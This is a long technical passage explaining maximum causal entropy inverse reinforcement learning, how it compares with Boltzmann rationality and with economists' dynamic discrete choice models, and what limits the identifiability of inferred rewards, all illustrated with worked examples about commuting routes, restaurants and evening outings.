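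Q^soft(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V^soft(s′)

V^soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q^soft(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q^soft(s, a) − V^soft(s)).

Repeating this calculation backward to the first step is called soft value iteration. It replaces the maximum over actions in ordinary value iteration with a log-sum-exp. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

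Suppose each minute of the commuter's drive has a reward of −0.1. In a jam, staying in the queue is worth −4 and taking the side streets is worth −3. The soft value of the jam is log(e⁻⁴ + e⁻³) = −2.69, slightly higher than the −3 of her best action, because soft value also rewards the unpredictability that two options allow. The motorway's soft Q is −1 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2.69) = −2.34, against −3 for the river road. She therefore takes the motorway on 66% of mornings, and when she meets a jam she takes the side streets 73% of the time.

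A more general version multiplies the entropy bonus by a weight α. The soft value becomes α log Σ_a exp(Q^soft(s, a)/α), and the policy becomes exp((Q^soft − V^soft)/α). As α shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum and the model approaches the optimality model. As with β, α can't be separated from the scale of the reward weights using demonstrations alone. The derivation above fixes α at 1, so the size of the fitted weights reflects both how consistent the demonstrator is and how much she cares.

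When a task has a finite number of steps, the soft values depend on how many steps remain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) reports that Bloem and Bambos extended the method to endless tasks in 2014. If two guesses at the soft values differ by at most *d*, one round of the recursion brings them to within γ*d* of each other, so when γ is below 1, repeated rounds converge to the same soft values from any starting guess.

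The argument that the multipliers solve the original problem is secure if that problem is convex, so that any local optimum is the global one. Gleave and Toyer note that it isn't convex in general when the unknowns are the probabilities at each step. The chance of reaching a late state is a product of several of these probabilities, so the constraints are nonlinear. The proof in Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper makes the constraints linear by taking the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences as the unknowns. There is no such remedy in general for ordinary entropy. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) cites a proof that finding the policy with the highest ordinary entropy is a non-convex problem even in an MDP. The 2010 proof also requires that some policy can achieve the target averages and that every action keeps a positive probability.

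### Fitting the weights

The algorithm starts from any weights and repeats three steps.

1. It runs soft value iteration backwards to get the policy for the current weights.
2. It runs that policy forwards from the start, works out how often each state and action comes up, and adds up the expected features μ(π).
3. It changes the weights by a small multiple of μ̂ − μ(π).

If the commuter spends more time by the river than the model predicts, the weight on river minutes goes up, which increases the predicted time by the river under the next policy. The weights stop changing when the predicted averages match the observed ones.

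The simplest case has one state and two actions. Action *a* has feature 1, action *b* has feature 0, and the demonstrator picks *a* 75% of the time. With weight θ, the model gives *a* a probability of e^θ/(e^θ + 1). At θ = 0 this is 0.5, which is 0.25 too low, so a gradient step with step size 1 moves θ to 0.25. The probability is now 0.56, and the next two steps move θ to 0.44 and 0.58. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and θ converges to ln 3, or about 1.10, where the probability is 0.75. The soft value of the state is then ln(3 + 1) ≈ 1.39, and the probability of *a* is exp(1.10 − 1.39) ≈ 0.75.

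If the demonstrator had picked *a* every time, no finite weight would match, and θ would grow without limit. This can easily happen by chance in a short log. A common remedy is to require the averages to match only within some tolerance, which amounts to penalizing the absolute size of the weights, as Ziebart and colleagues explained in 2008. With a tolerance of 0.05, the fit stops at a probability of 95% and a weight of 2.94. The tolerance determines this weight, because the log sets no upper limit on it.

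In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the fit on imperfect demonstrations in a helicopter simulator. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed to hover optimally, and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. A margin-based method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, produced a controller that did badly under the true cost, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The controller that was optimal for the MCE cost function did better than the demonstrations, and the paper proves that it can never do worse when costs are quadratic, as they were here. However, the demonstrator's errors were random noise around an optimal plan, which suits a model that treats errors as randomness in each action.

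### Why this is also maximum likelihood

An observer might instead skip the entropy argument, assume that the demonstrator follows the soft policy, and look for the weights that make the log most probable. For a linear reward, this gives the same answer. The log-probability of the actions in a trajectory, with later steps discounted, is

Σ_t γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t) = Σ_t γᵗ [Q^soft(s_t, a_t) − V^soft(s_t)].

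Each Q^soft contains the features of the current step and the expected soft value of the next state. If next states appear in the log as often as the transition probabilities predict, then averaged over the log, that expected value cancels against the V^soft subtracted at the following step. Only the features and the first soft value are left:

L(θ) = θ·μ̂ − V^soft(s₀).

The Lagrangian, evaluated at its best policy, is V^soft(s₀) − θ·μ̂, which equals −L(θ). The multiplier method minimises this over θ, so it maximises the likelihood. When θ changes, a log-sum-exp changes by the policy-weighted average change in its Q^soft values. Applying this at every step shows that the slope of V^soft(s₀) is μ(π). The slope of L is therefore μ̂ − μ(π), the quantity used to update the weights. In the one-state example, L(θ) = 0.75θ − log(e^θ + 1), which peaks at θ = ln 3.

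Gleave and Toyer give two conditions for this equivalence. When γ is below 1, L isn't a true likelihood, because discounting gives later actions less weight. The cancellation also requires a log long enough for random variation to average out, and a short one can have severe consequences.

Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on 80% of mornings and 40 minutes on the rest, with no choice at the interchange, and the river road always takes 30. The commuter takes the motorway on fifteen mornings out of twenty, and six of the fifteen are jammed instead of the expected three. (Six or more jams would occur about 6% of the time.) Her drives average 28.5 minutes. If the model gives the motorway a probability of *p*, it predicts an average of 30 − 6*p* minutes, so matching her average requires *p* = 25%. The fitted weight then implies that she likes long drives. Maximizing the likelihood of her actions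 instead gives *p* = 75% and a weight that implies she dislikes long drives just as strongly. Computing her average from her choices and the known odds of a jam fixes the mismatch, because it gives 25.5 minutes and therefore the correct 75%.

### When the reward is a neural network

A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features θ·φ(s, a), because the likelihood does not require the reward to have that form. Many later methods use one, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. The algorithm changes little, except that it now computes how much a small change in each network parameter would change the reward, and compares the average over the log with the average over the model's own behaviour.

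The original justification does not hold for a network. With a linear reward, the observer lists the features in advance, and matching their averages guarantees equal performance under every possible set of weights. A network has no such list. The averages of its slopes match at the end of training, but the slopes depend on the parameters that training reached, so the match does not guarantee equal performance under rewards that the network could represent with other parameters. The worst-case argument also fails, because in it the opponent could choose only habits that share a fixed set of averages. The likelihood may also have several peaks, and training can stop at a poor one.

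When the reward is a neural network, the method is just maximum likelihood under the assumption that the person follows the soft policy. Gleave and Toyer observe that it still seems to work well in practice. But anyone who uses it has to justify the entropy bonus as a description of how people behave, not as caution on the observer's part.

Kernel methods allow very flexible rewards that are still linear in a large, implicit set of features, so the multiplier argument still applies. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses them to model very large populations of interacting agents, and describes the policy with the highest causal entropy as the "least biased explanation of the data". This description depends on the chosen kernel, because the kernel determines which averages have to match.

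### Where the trajectory version goes wrong

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when every action has only one possible outcome. In that case, the soft values cancel along each trajectory, so the trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward). The 2008 paper applied its model to taxi routes and treated the road network as deterministic, so the two models agree in that application.

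For random outcomes, the 2008 paper multiplied this weight by the probability of the transitions along the way:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(θ·f_ξ) × Π_t T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Their 2010 paper criticised it, and Ziebart's thesis that year, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, contains an example of the failure. Gleave and Toyer later simplified that example.

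In a similar example, the demonstrator can take a safe route worth 1 or a gamble that yields 3 or −100 with equal probability. The safe trajectory has weight e¹ = 2.72, the winning trajectory has weight 0.5 × e³ = 10.04, and the losing one has a weight of almost zero. The trajectory version gives the gamble a probability of 79%, even though its expected value is −48.5. In the causal version, Q^soft is 1 for the safe route and −48.5 for the gamble, so the gamble has a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10²¹.

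Almost all of the 79% is wins. No person could produce this result, since even someone who always gambled would win only half the time. The formula has changed the coin's odds as well as the person's choices. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) makes the general point that when transitions are random, the entropy-maximising distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

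In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) traces the fault to the recursion. The causal version averages the values of the possible next states, but the trajectory version uses log E[exp(V^soft(s′))], in which the best outcome dominates. The gamble is then worth log(0.5 × e³ + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰⁰) = 2.31, which is the value of winning minus log 2. It is as if the demonstrator could make the coin land her way by giving up 0.69 in reward. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey interpreted the formula the same way in 2010 and called that interpretation "disconcerting".

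In IRL the fault distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator's true rewards for the outcomes are 1, 3 and −100, and she takes the safe route all 100 times. Under these rewards, the trajectory version gives this log a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁷. An observer who uses that version, knows the other two rewards and fits only the reward for winning will set it far below its true value. Even to predict one gamble in 100, the observer would have to set it at −2.9, and would wrongly conclude that she dislikes winning, when she actually prefers it to the safe route. Under the causal version, the true reward of 3 predicts the log almost perfectly. So does any reward for winning up to about 80, because a person who always avoids the gamble reveals little about how much she would enjoy winning it.

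Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly defend the older formula. They derive it exactly, as the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to the environment's own dynamics while matching the features. They also found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model only approximated its expected features, and that an exact algorithm recovered rewards better. The derivation gives the formula a clear meaning, but a distribution that stays close to the dynamics can still depart from them, and in the gamble the formula still gives the same 79%.

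In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two versions on a pursuit game. Three simulated agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a square with the others, and an attempted move could fail up to 80% of the time. In six such games, the researchers fitted both models to five trajectories and used them to predict the agents' actions in another. The causal version consistently predicted the actions better, even though the agents followed optimal policies for randomly drawn planning horizons rather than the MCE model.

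## How do the two models differ in what they say about mistakes?

When α = 1/β, Boltzmann rationality and the MCE model give the same probabilities for any choice that doesn't lead to another choice. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × its reward). The models differ when one choice leads to another, because they assign different values to the later choice.

### What a later choice is worth

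Suppose an action leads to a state with two options, worth 1 and 0, and β = α = 1. Both models predict that a person in this state takes the better option 73% of the time, but they differ in how she values the state in advance. Under Boltzmann rationality over Q*, it is worth 1, because she expects to take the better option. In the self-consistent version that Cundy and Filan describe, she accounts for her 27% chance of a mistake, so the state is worth 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73. In the MCE model, it is worth log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31, which is the average reward of 0.73 plus a bonus of 0.58 for the entropy of her choice.

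If the state offered only the option worth 1, its value would be 1 in all three versions. Adding the worse option leaves that value unchanged under Q*, lowers it by 0.27 if she foresees her slips, and raises it by 0.31 in the MCE model. Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house because she knows she would eat them is guarding against a slip. In the MCE model an extra option always raises the value of a state, so an observer using that model would have to explain the lack of biscuits some other way, perhaps by a dislike of them.

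When there are few choices to make, the versions are hard to tell apart. With a reward of −0.1 for each minute of driving, the commuter takes the motorway on 65% of mornings under Q*, 63% if she allows for her slips at a jammed interchange, and 66% under the MCE model.

### One dish or ten

The gap widens when one action leads to many more options than another. Suppose a person is choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A serves a single dish, worth 1 to her, and restaurant B serves *n* dishes worth 0.5 each. Under Q*, restaurant B is worth 0.5 however long its menu is, so she goes there with probability e^0.5/(e¹ + e^0.5), or 38%. Allowing for her slips changes nothing, since all the dishes at B are equally good. In the MCE model, B is worth log(n × e^0.5) = 0.5 + log n, and

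P(B) = n e^0.5 / (e¹ + n e^0.5).

In the MCE model, the probability that she chooses the restaurant with the lower reward is 38% with one dish, 55% with two and 86% with ten. She is more likely to choose it than the better restaurant whenever α log n exceeds the reward she gives up, where n is the number of dishes. Boltzmann rationality over Q* can never make a worse action likelier than a better one.

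On a road map the effect can be large. Suppose β is 0.49 per minute, the value that matched the commuter's log, and she can take either a single motorway route or a route through town that takes 14 minutes longer. If the town route has ten junctions, each with two equally good ways on to the next, there are 1,024 ways through town. In the MCE model, these add an entropy bonus worth about 14 minutes, which offsets the extra driving time, so she drives through town on about half of all mornings. Under Q*, she takes the town route about one morning in a thousand.

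Boltzmann rationality over whole trajectories agrees with the MCE model here, as Gleave and Toyer prove for deterministic tasks. With ten dishes at B, there are eleven possible dinners. Dinner at A has weight e¹ = 2.72, and each dinner at B has weight e^0.5 = 1.65. Dinner at A is the most likely single outcome, at 14% compared with 8.6% for each dinner at B, but the ten dinners at B together have a probability of 86%.

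Rawat and Rust regard this counting of paths as an advantage. They criticise Ramachandran and Amir's model, which uses Q*, for "label bias", its tendency to favour paths with fewer branches even when the total rewards are equal. For example, when the commuter has one 30-minute route to the left and two to the right, that model predicts that she takes the left route on half her trips, while the MCE model predicts a third for each route. But equal treatment makes sense only if the routes really are different. If the two right-hand routes differ only in which lane she drives in, drawing them separately raises the MCE model's predicted share of right turns from a half to two-thirds, even though the road is the same.

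Boltzmann rationality over Q* depends on the observer's description in another way. It gives the ten lesser dishes a combined probability of 38% only because the observer has divided the evening into two choices, first the restaurant and then the dish. If all eleven dishes were on one menu, it would give those ten 86%. The MCE model gives them 86% either way.

An observer who knew the rewards could soon tell which model fitted her behaviour better by seeing whether she went to B on 38% or 86% of evenings. In IRL the rewards are unknown, and the two models can fit the same behaviour by inferring different rewards. Suppose she goes to B on 86% of evenings and orders its ten dishes equally often, and the observer knows that the dish at A has a reward of 1. The MCE model fits this behaviour perfectly if each dish at B has a reward of 0.5, and Boltzmann rationality over Q* does if each has a reward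 of 2.80. If B then cuts its menu to one dish, an assistant using the MCE estimate will send her to A, while one using the Boltzmann estimate will keep sending her to B.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists arrived at the MCE model's equations more than twenty years earlier without assuming that anyone makes mistakes or likes randomness. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each bus came in for repair once a month, as Iskhakov explains in a course notebook, and Zurcher either gave it ordinary maintenance or replaced the engine. Rust hypothesized that Zurcher followed an optimal rule based on everything he could see, including details about each bus that the model left out. Zurcher might replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage because the first was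 making a strange noise.

In a dynamic discrete choice model of this kind, the payoff from an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where the person sees ε(a) but the observer doesn't. ε(a) covers anything else that makes the action more or less attractive at that moment, such as a mood or a fact about an engine. In the standard version, each ε(a) follows a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, and the person gets new, independent values at every step. She then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where Q(s, a) includes the expected payoff from later steps. To an observer who can't see ε, her choices follow the softmax rule, by the same argument as for a single choice.

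The remaining step is to find what a state is worth before she knows her ε values there. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the full proof. The chance that every total Q(s, a) + ε(a) falls below some number is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one per action. That product is itself a Gumbel probability, for a single noisy quantity with an average of log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)). So

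V(s) = E[max_a (Q(s, a) + ε(a))] = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)),

which is the soft value of the MCE model with α = 1. A wider spread of ε corresponds to a larger α. With the same rewards and discount factor, the two models therefore give the same probability to every trajectory, and Kang concludes that records of states and actions cannot distinguish them.

The entropy bonus is the average ε of the option she takes. In the state with options worth 1 and 0, she takes the option worth 0 only when her momentary taste for it is strong enough to make it the better choice, so the 27% of choices that looked like mistakes were all right. Its ε averages 1.31 when she takes it, while the ε of the option worth 1 averages 0.31 when she takes that one. Either way, she gets 1.31 on average, counting both the option's worth and its ε. Across all her choices, the average ε of the option she takes is 0.58, which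 is exactly the entropy of her choice.

Extra options have real value on this account. If her appetite for each dish varies from day to day, choosing the best of ten dishes that evening will suit her much better than picking a dish in advance. If each of the ten dishes is worth 0.5 on average, her favourite of the evening is worth 2.80 on average, so going to B on most evenings is sensible.

The size of that benefit depends on the assumptions about ε. If the ten dishes are ten names for the same stew, her appetite for all of them rises and falls together, B is worth only 0.5, and she goes there 38% of the time. The assumption that ε averages zero also matters. Kang notes that a different average would not change behaviour in a task that never ends. It would change her choice of restaurant, because B involves a second choice and A does not. With the uncentred Gumbel noise in McFadden's model,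 which averages 0.58, the probability of her going to B when it has two dishes would rise from 55% to 68%.

Lasting tastes are a further difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), which relates the economists' model to IRL, states that any link between one step's ε and the next must pass through the observed state. Someone who doesn't want fish for a week violates this requirement unless the observer records it. Rawat and Rust call both this assumption and the Gumbel distribution restrictive, and say that economists adopt them largely to keep the calculations manageable.

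Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated Rust's twelve estimates and his six main tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead or considered only immediate costs. These tests can't show whether Zurcher replaced a low-mileage engine because he knew something about it or because he misjudged it.

### What an assistant should do with the inferred reward

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes three ways to derive the same softmax rule. The entropy can represent the observer's ignorance, tastes that the observer can't see, or something the person values for itself. All three interpretations predict the same choices, but they imply different things about what would be good for her. Gleave and Toyer also describe the entropy bonus as a way to model random mistakes, in which case the noise is worth nothing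 to her.

Suppose an assistant knows that the dish at A is worth 1 and that each of the ten dishes at B is worth 0.5 on average, and it has to arrange her dinner. The average value of each plan to her depends on what lies behind her noisy choices:

| Plan | Slips | Unseen tastes | Liking for randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book B and order a dish in advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
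| Book B and have the assistant pick a dish at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.80 |
| Book B and let her order there | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The last column assumes that she enjoys the unpredictability itself, whoever produces it. If her noisy choices are slips, the assistant should book A. If they reflect unseen tastes, it should book B but let her order. In that case, an assistant that copied her habits by ordering at random would match her record perfectly but lose her 2.30 per dinner, because its choices would not depend on her appetite that evening.

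The observer's-ignorance reading has no column because it doesn't specify where the noise comes from. It can justify a forecast, which may be enough to decide how many tables B should set. An assistant that acts for her also needs to know which column applies, and the maximum-entropy argument doesn't determine that.

An engineer who chooses the MCE model because people make mistakes fits rewards using equations that count the chance to make a mistake later as a gain. Suppose the diner does make mistakes, and goes to B on 38% of evenings, as Boltzmann rationality over Q* predicts for these rewards. With ten dishes on the menu, the MCE model fits that figure only if each dish is worth −1.80, so the assistant would conclude that she dislikes food she enjoys.

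### Why would anyone value entropy?

Rawat and Rust criticize the third reading because "it is not clear why individuals should care about the entropy of a policy". In the economists' model, a person cares about a policy only for the rewards it brings. In reinforcement learning, the bonus makes an algorithm keep trying every action while it learns, but this reason for including it applies only partly to people. Someone new to a town has good reason to try several restaurants, but she will try fewer as she finds out which she likes. The bonus stays the same however much she knows.

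A liking for variety doesn't justify the bonus either. Someone who strictly alternates between two restaurants gets variety, but where she ate yesterday determines where she eats today. If the state includes yesterday's restaurant, her choice has zero entropy.

One reply is that entropy is part of the observer's forecast, so the person choosing doesn't have to value it. This answers the objection, but it means dropping the claim that the entropy bonus describes the person. An assistant then has no basis for treating additional options as a benefit.

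Economists reply that entropy measures rewards the observer can't see. That is plausible when someone is choosing dinner, or when a mechanic can hear an engine that the observer can't, but much less plausible when the observer already knows what the person wants. A chess player who blunders away her queen in a game she is trying to win has made a mistake, and a hidden, momentary reward for losing the queen is a poor explanation. Rawat and Rust themselves point out that programs such as AlphaZero beat every human player, so people cannot be perfect optimisers. They add that researchers have done little to adapt either field's methods to imperfect optimisers.

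A third reply is that thinking and gathering information take effort. Rawat and Rust cite Matějka and McKay's single-decision model in support. Even where this reply holds, it doesn't justify assigning higher values to longer menus, as the MCE model does. In Ortega and Braun's version with a uniform default, the value of a menu is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) instead of the sum. Ten dishes worth 0.5 each are then worth 0.5 together, and she goes to B 38% of the time however many dishes it serves. The state with options worth 1 and 0 is worth 0.62, less than the better option alone. A longer menu can still help her if she doesn't yet know which dishes are good and can find out with little effort, but she gains nothing from having ten dishes if she already knows they are equally good.

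## How much of a reward can be recovered if the model is right?

Suppose one of the two models describes a demonstrator exactly, and the observer knows her environment and has an unlimited record of her behaviour. The observer can then work out her policy to any precision, but many different rewards produce that policy. Whether those rewards are interchangeable depends on where someone will use the learned reward.

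### What mistakes reveal

A perfect optimiser's choices show only which option is best. If the commuter always takes the motorway, the river road might be one minute worse or an hour worse. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds that she takes the motorway depend on how much better it is, so we can infer the difference from how often she mistakenly takes the river road. If she takes the motorway on 73% of mornings, it is better by ln(73/27)/β, or about 1/β. If she takes it on 95% of mornings, it is better by about 2.9/β.

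*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows the same for comparisons between trajectories. With enough repetitions, choices with Boltzmann mistakes narrow down the reward more than perfect choices, which reveal only which trajectory is better. The frequency of the mistakes also reveals how far apart the two trajectories are in reward.

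This measure of strength comes from the assumed shape of the noise. Under the crude 95% rule, the size of the gap can't be inferred from the split. If the noise on each route is Gumbel, the gap for a 95/5 split is 3.0 times the gap for a 73/27 split, and the gap for a 99.9/0.1 split is 6.9 times as large. If the noise is normally distributed, those ratios are 2.7 and 5.0. An observer who is sure only that she chooses better options more often can learn the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

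### Caring more or erring less

Since choices determine only the product of β and the reward, they are a poor guide to how much one person cares compared with another. If the commuter takes the motorway on 95% of mornings and a neighbour with the same two routes takes it on 73%, the commuter may care about time three times as much, or her β may be three times as high. An observer who is unsure of the whole behavioural model, and not just of β, can explain the same choices with far more combinations of preferences and errors.

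This doesn't affect an assistant that plans for one person, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It does matter if the assistant must decide which of the two neighbours gets the faster car. The driving logs seem to show that the commuter would gain more from it, but they may give that impression only because she makes fewer mistakes.

The relative sizes of one person's rewards are easier to learn. If the queue at a jammed interchange differs from the side streets only in taking ten minutes longer, we can use the commuter's choices there to find the β that her choice of road leaves undetermined. If she queues in one jam out of 135, β is 0.49 per minute. At that value, we would infer from her log that she has no taste for the river view. This assumes that she is equally consistent at home and at the interchange. It also takes a long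 time, because at these rates she joins a queue about once in 700 mornings, or once in three years of commuting.

### Moving reward between steps

A second ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. Potential shaping gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where final states have a potential of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal. Each potential adds to the total when the person enters a state and comes off again, equally discounted, when she leaves. Along any trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all her options.

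Suppose a person can go to the cinema, worth 3 to her on arrival, or to the park, worth 1. Going home afterwards is worth 0, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. If we give the park a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, arriving at the park becomes worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and leaving it becomes worth −10. The trip to the park is still worth 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so both rewards predict that she goes to the cinema on 88% of evenings. But the new reward describes a person who loves arriving at the park and hates leaving it, rather than one who mildly enjoys it.

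Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the full set of rewards that lead to a given MCE policy. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, rearranging the formula for the policy gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The soft values v(s) can be any numbers, and each choice of v produces a different reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. A task with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 40 independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves 10 free numbers, one per state.

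Cao and colleagues simulated a demonstrator in a task of this size, with γ = 0.95, and gave their algorithm her exact policy. From six random starting points, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced her policy almost perfectly, but it didn't recover the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the policy had no sampling error.

### Moving reward between outcomes

If the reward can also depend on the next state s′, a third ambiguity arises. The observer can raise the reward for one outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. They prove that, when β is known, either a Boltzmann-rational policy over Q* or an MCE policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

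The commuter's drive to the interchange takes ten minutes whether or not she finds a jam there, so its true reward is −10 either way. The interchange is clear on 80% of mornings. A reward of −5 when it is clear and −30 when it is jammed has the same average, 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−30) = −10. Both rewards therefore predict the same choices, although the second implies that she finds jams distressing apart from the time they take.

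### When does the ambiguity matter?

The remaining ambiguity in the reward doesn't affect planning in the environment where the observer recorded the behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. These are the same three changes that Boltzmann and MCE behaviour leaves undetermined when β is unknown. The observer can therefore use a complete record to work out how the person's reward ranks all possible policies. From an optimal demonstrator, the observer can learn only which policies are best, which is little help to an assistant that can't follow any of them and must choose among the others.

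The two rewards can favour different routes in a new environment. Suppose the chance of a jam rises from 20% to 40%. Under the true reward, the motorway is now worth −10 + 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−30) = −28, which is still better than the river road at −30. Under the redistributed reward, the first leg averages −15 and the motorway is worth −33. An assistant that learned this reward would send her along the river road and add an average of two minutes to her morning drive.

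The error can be much larger. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's transition probabilities change, redistribution can give it any expected reward in the new environment. For instance, a reward of −20 when the interchange is clear and +30 when it is jammed also averages −10 in the old traffic, but it averages 0 in the new traffic, as if the drive to the interchange took no time.

One response is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that averaging a reward over its outcomes gives an equivalent reward only for one set of transition probabilities. If the commuter really does hate jams, the average reward for setting out for the motorway depends on the traffic, so a fixed number for that action will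 be wrong as soon as the traffic changes.

Potential shaping is harmless under new transition probabilities if the reward includes s′, but it can be harmful when the discount factor changes. Suppose an assistant uses the shaped reward for the park but plans with γ = 0.5. The penalty of 10 for leaving the park is discounted to 5, so it no longer cancels the reward of 10 for arriving. The assistant values the outing at 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the cinema's 3, and sends her to the park.

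### Watching more than one demonstrator

The same failure can be used to find the right reward. If a second person has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, the original reward predicts that he goes to the cinema on 88% of evenings and the shaped reward predicts 12%, so observing how often he goes rules out one of the two.

Cao and colleagues turn this into a general method for MCE demonstrators. Two people share a reward that depends on the state and the action, and the observer knows α. They differ in their discount factors or in the transition probabilities they face. Each person's policy gives a formula for the shared reward, with one unknown soft value per state. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for every state and action, or 50 equations for 20 unknowns in the task with 10 states and 5 actions. If enough of these equations are independent, they determine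 the reward up to a constant added to every step. In the simulation, adding the policy for γ = 0.25 let the algorithm recover the true reward up to such a constant from all six starting points, with small numerical errors.

The condition on the equations is hard to check in the form Cao and colleagues give. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition through shaping. The method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces the condition with an equivalent test that a computer can run. The test uses the rank of the matrix of the equations' coefficients, meaning the number of independent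 columns. With *n* states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1.

Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factors differ, the actions must also differ enough in where they lead. The evening out doesn't meet this condition. If both the cinema and the park give a bonus of 5 on arrival and a penalty of 5 on departure, this adds 5 − 5γ to every possible evening, so it changes nobody's choices, whatever their discount factor.

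Even if the demonstrators pass the test, the reward is hard to recover when they are too alike. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the original reward predicts that the second person goes to the cinema on 88% of evenings and the shaped reward predicts 87%, so the observer would need several thousand evenings to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can matter a great deal when the equations are nearly redundant.

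Assuming that two people share the same tastes is also a strong assumption. It is more plausible that one person's tastes stay the same when her surroundings change. If jams become twice as common, the commuter with β = 0.49 takes the motorway on 73% of mornings under her true reward, but on only 19% under the reward that adds a penalty of about 20 minutes for a jam. An observer can therefore use her choices during roadworks to distinguish between the two rewards, even if years of ordinary mornings could not separate them.

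### Deadlines, features and direct questions

A deadline can take the place of a second demonstrator in identifying the reward. On the last step of a task, the person's choices depend only on immediate rewards, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. If the evening in the example ended on arrival, the shaped reward would make the park worth 10 and the cinema 3, and its prediction would be plainly wrong. According to Cao and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to identify rewards from MCE behaviour in deterministic tasks with a fixed end.

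The result requires the reward to stay the same throughout the task and the person to be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. If she can only alternate between two groups of states, the observer can add a reward *c* in one group and subtract *c*/γ in the other without affecting her behaviour. Her possible routes must also differ enough in how much time she spends in each state. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any final reward that the observer knows.

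Restricting the form of the reward can also help. Rolland and colleagues show that identification becomes easier when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. If the features record only which venue she chose, the reward cannot include a penalty for leaving the park. Economists depend on restrictions like this to predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under a very high tax that had hardly varied, and then predicted the effects of lowering it. Such a forecast needs some assumption that still holds under the lower tax, such as that buyers treat a krone of tax like any other krone of the price.

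Another approach is to ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people do this with Boltzmann noise and a known β, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. The answers therefore distinguish rewards that differ by shaping or by redistribution among outcomes that can occur. If the person in the example compared only the arrival at the park with the arrival at the cinema, she would pick the park 12% of the time under the original reward and 99.9% of the time under the shaped one. The proof requires her to judge each arrival without thinking about what comes next, which may be hard. Comparing whole trajectories is more natural, but it doesn't rule out most forms of potential shaping.

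Some preferences can't be recovered no matter how many demonstrators the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks that contain an exogenous variable, one the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. If the commuter hates rain equally on both roads, her dislike never affects which one she takes. An assistant that only chooses her route doesn't need to know about it, but one advising her on whether to move somewhere sunnier would, and it couldn't learn this from her driving log.

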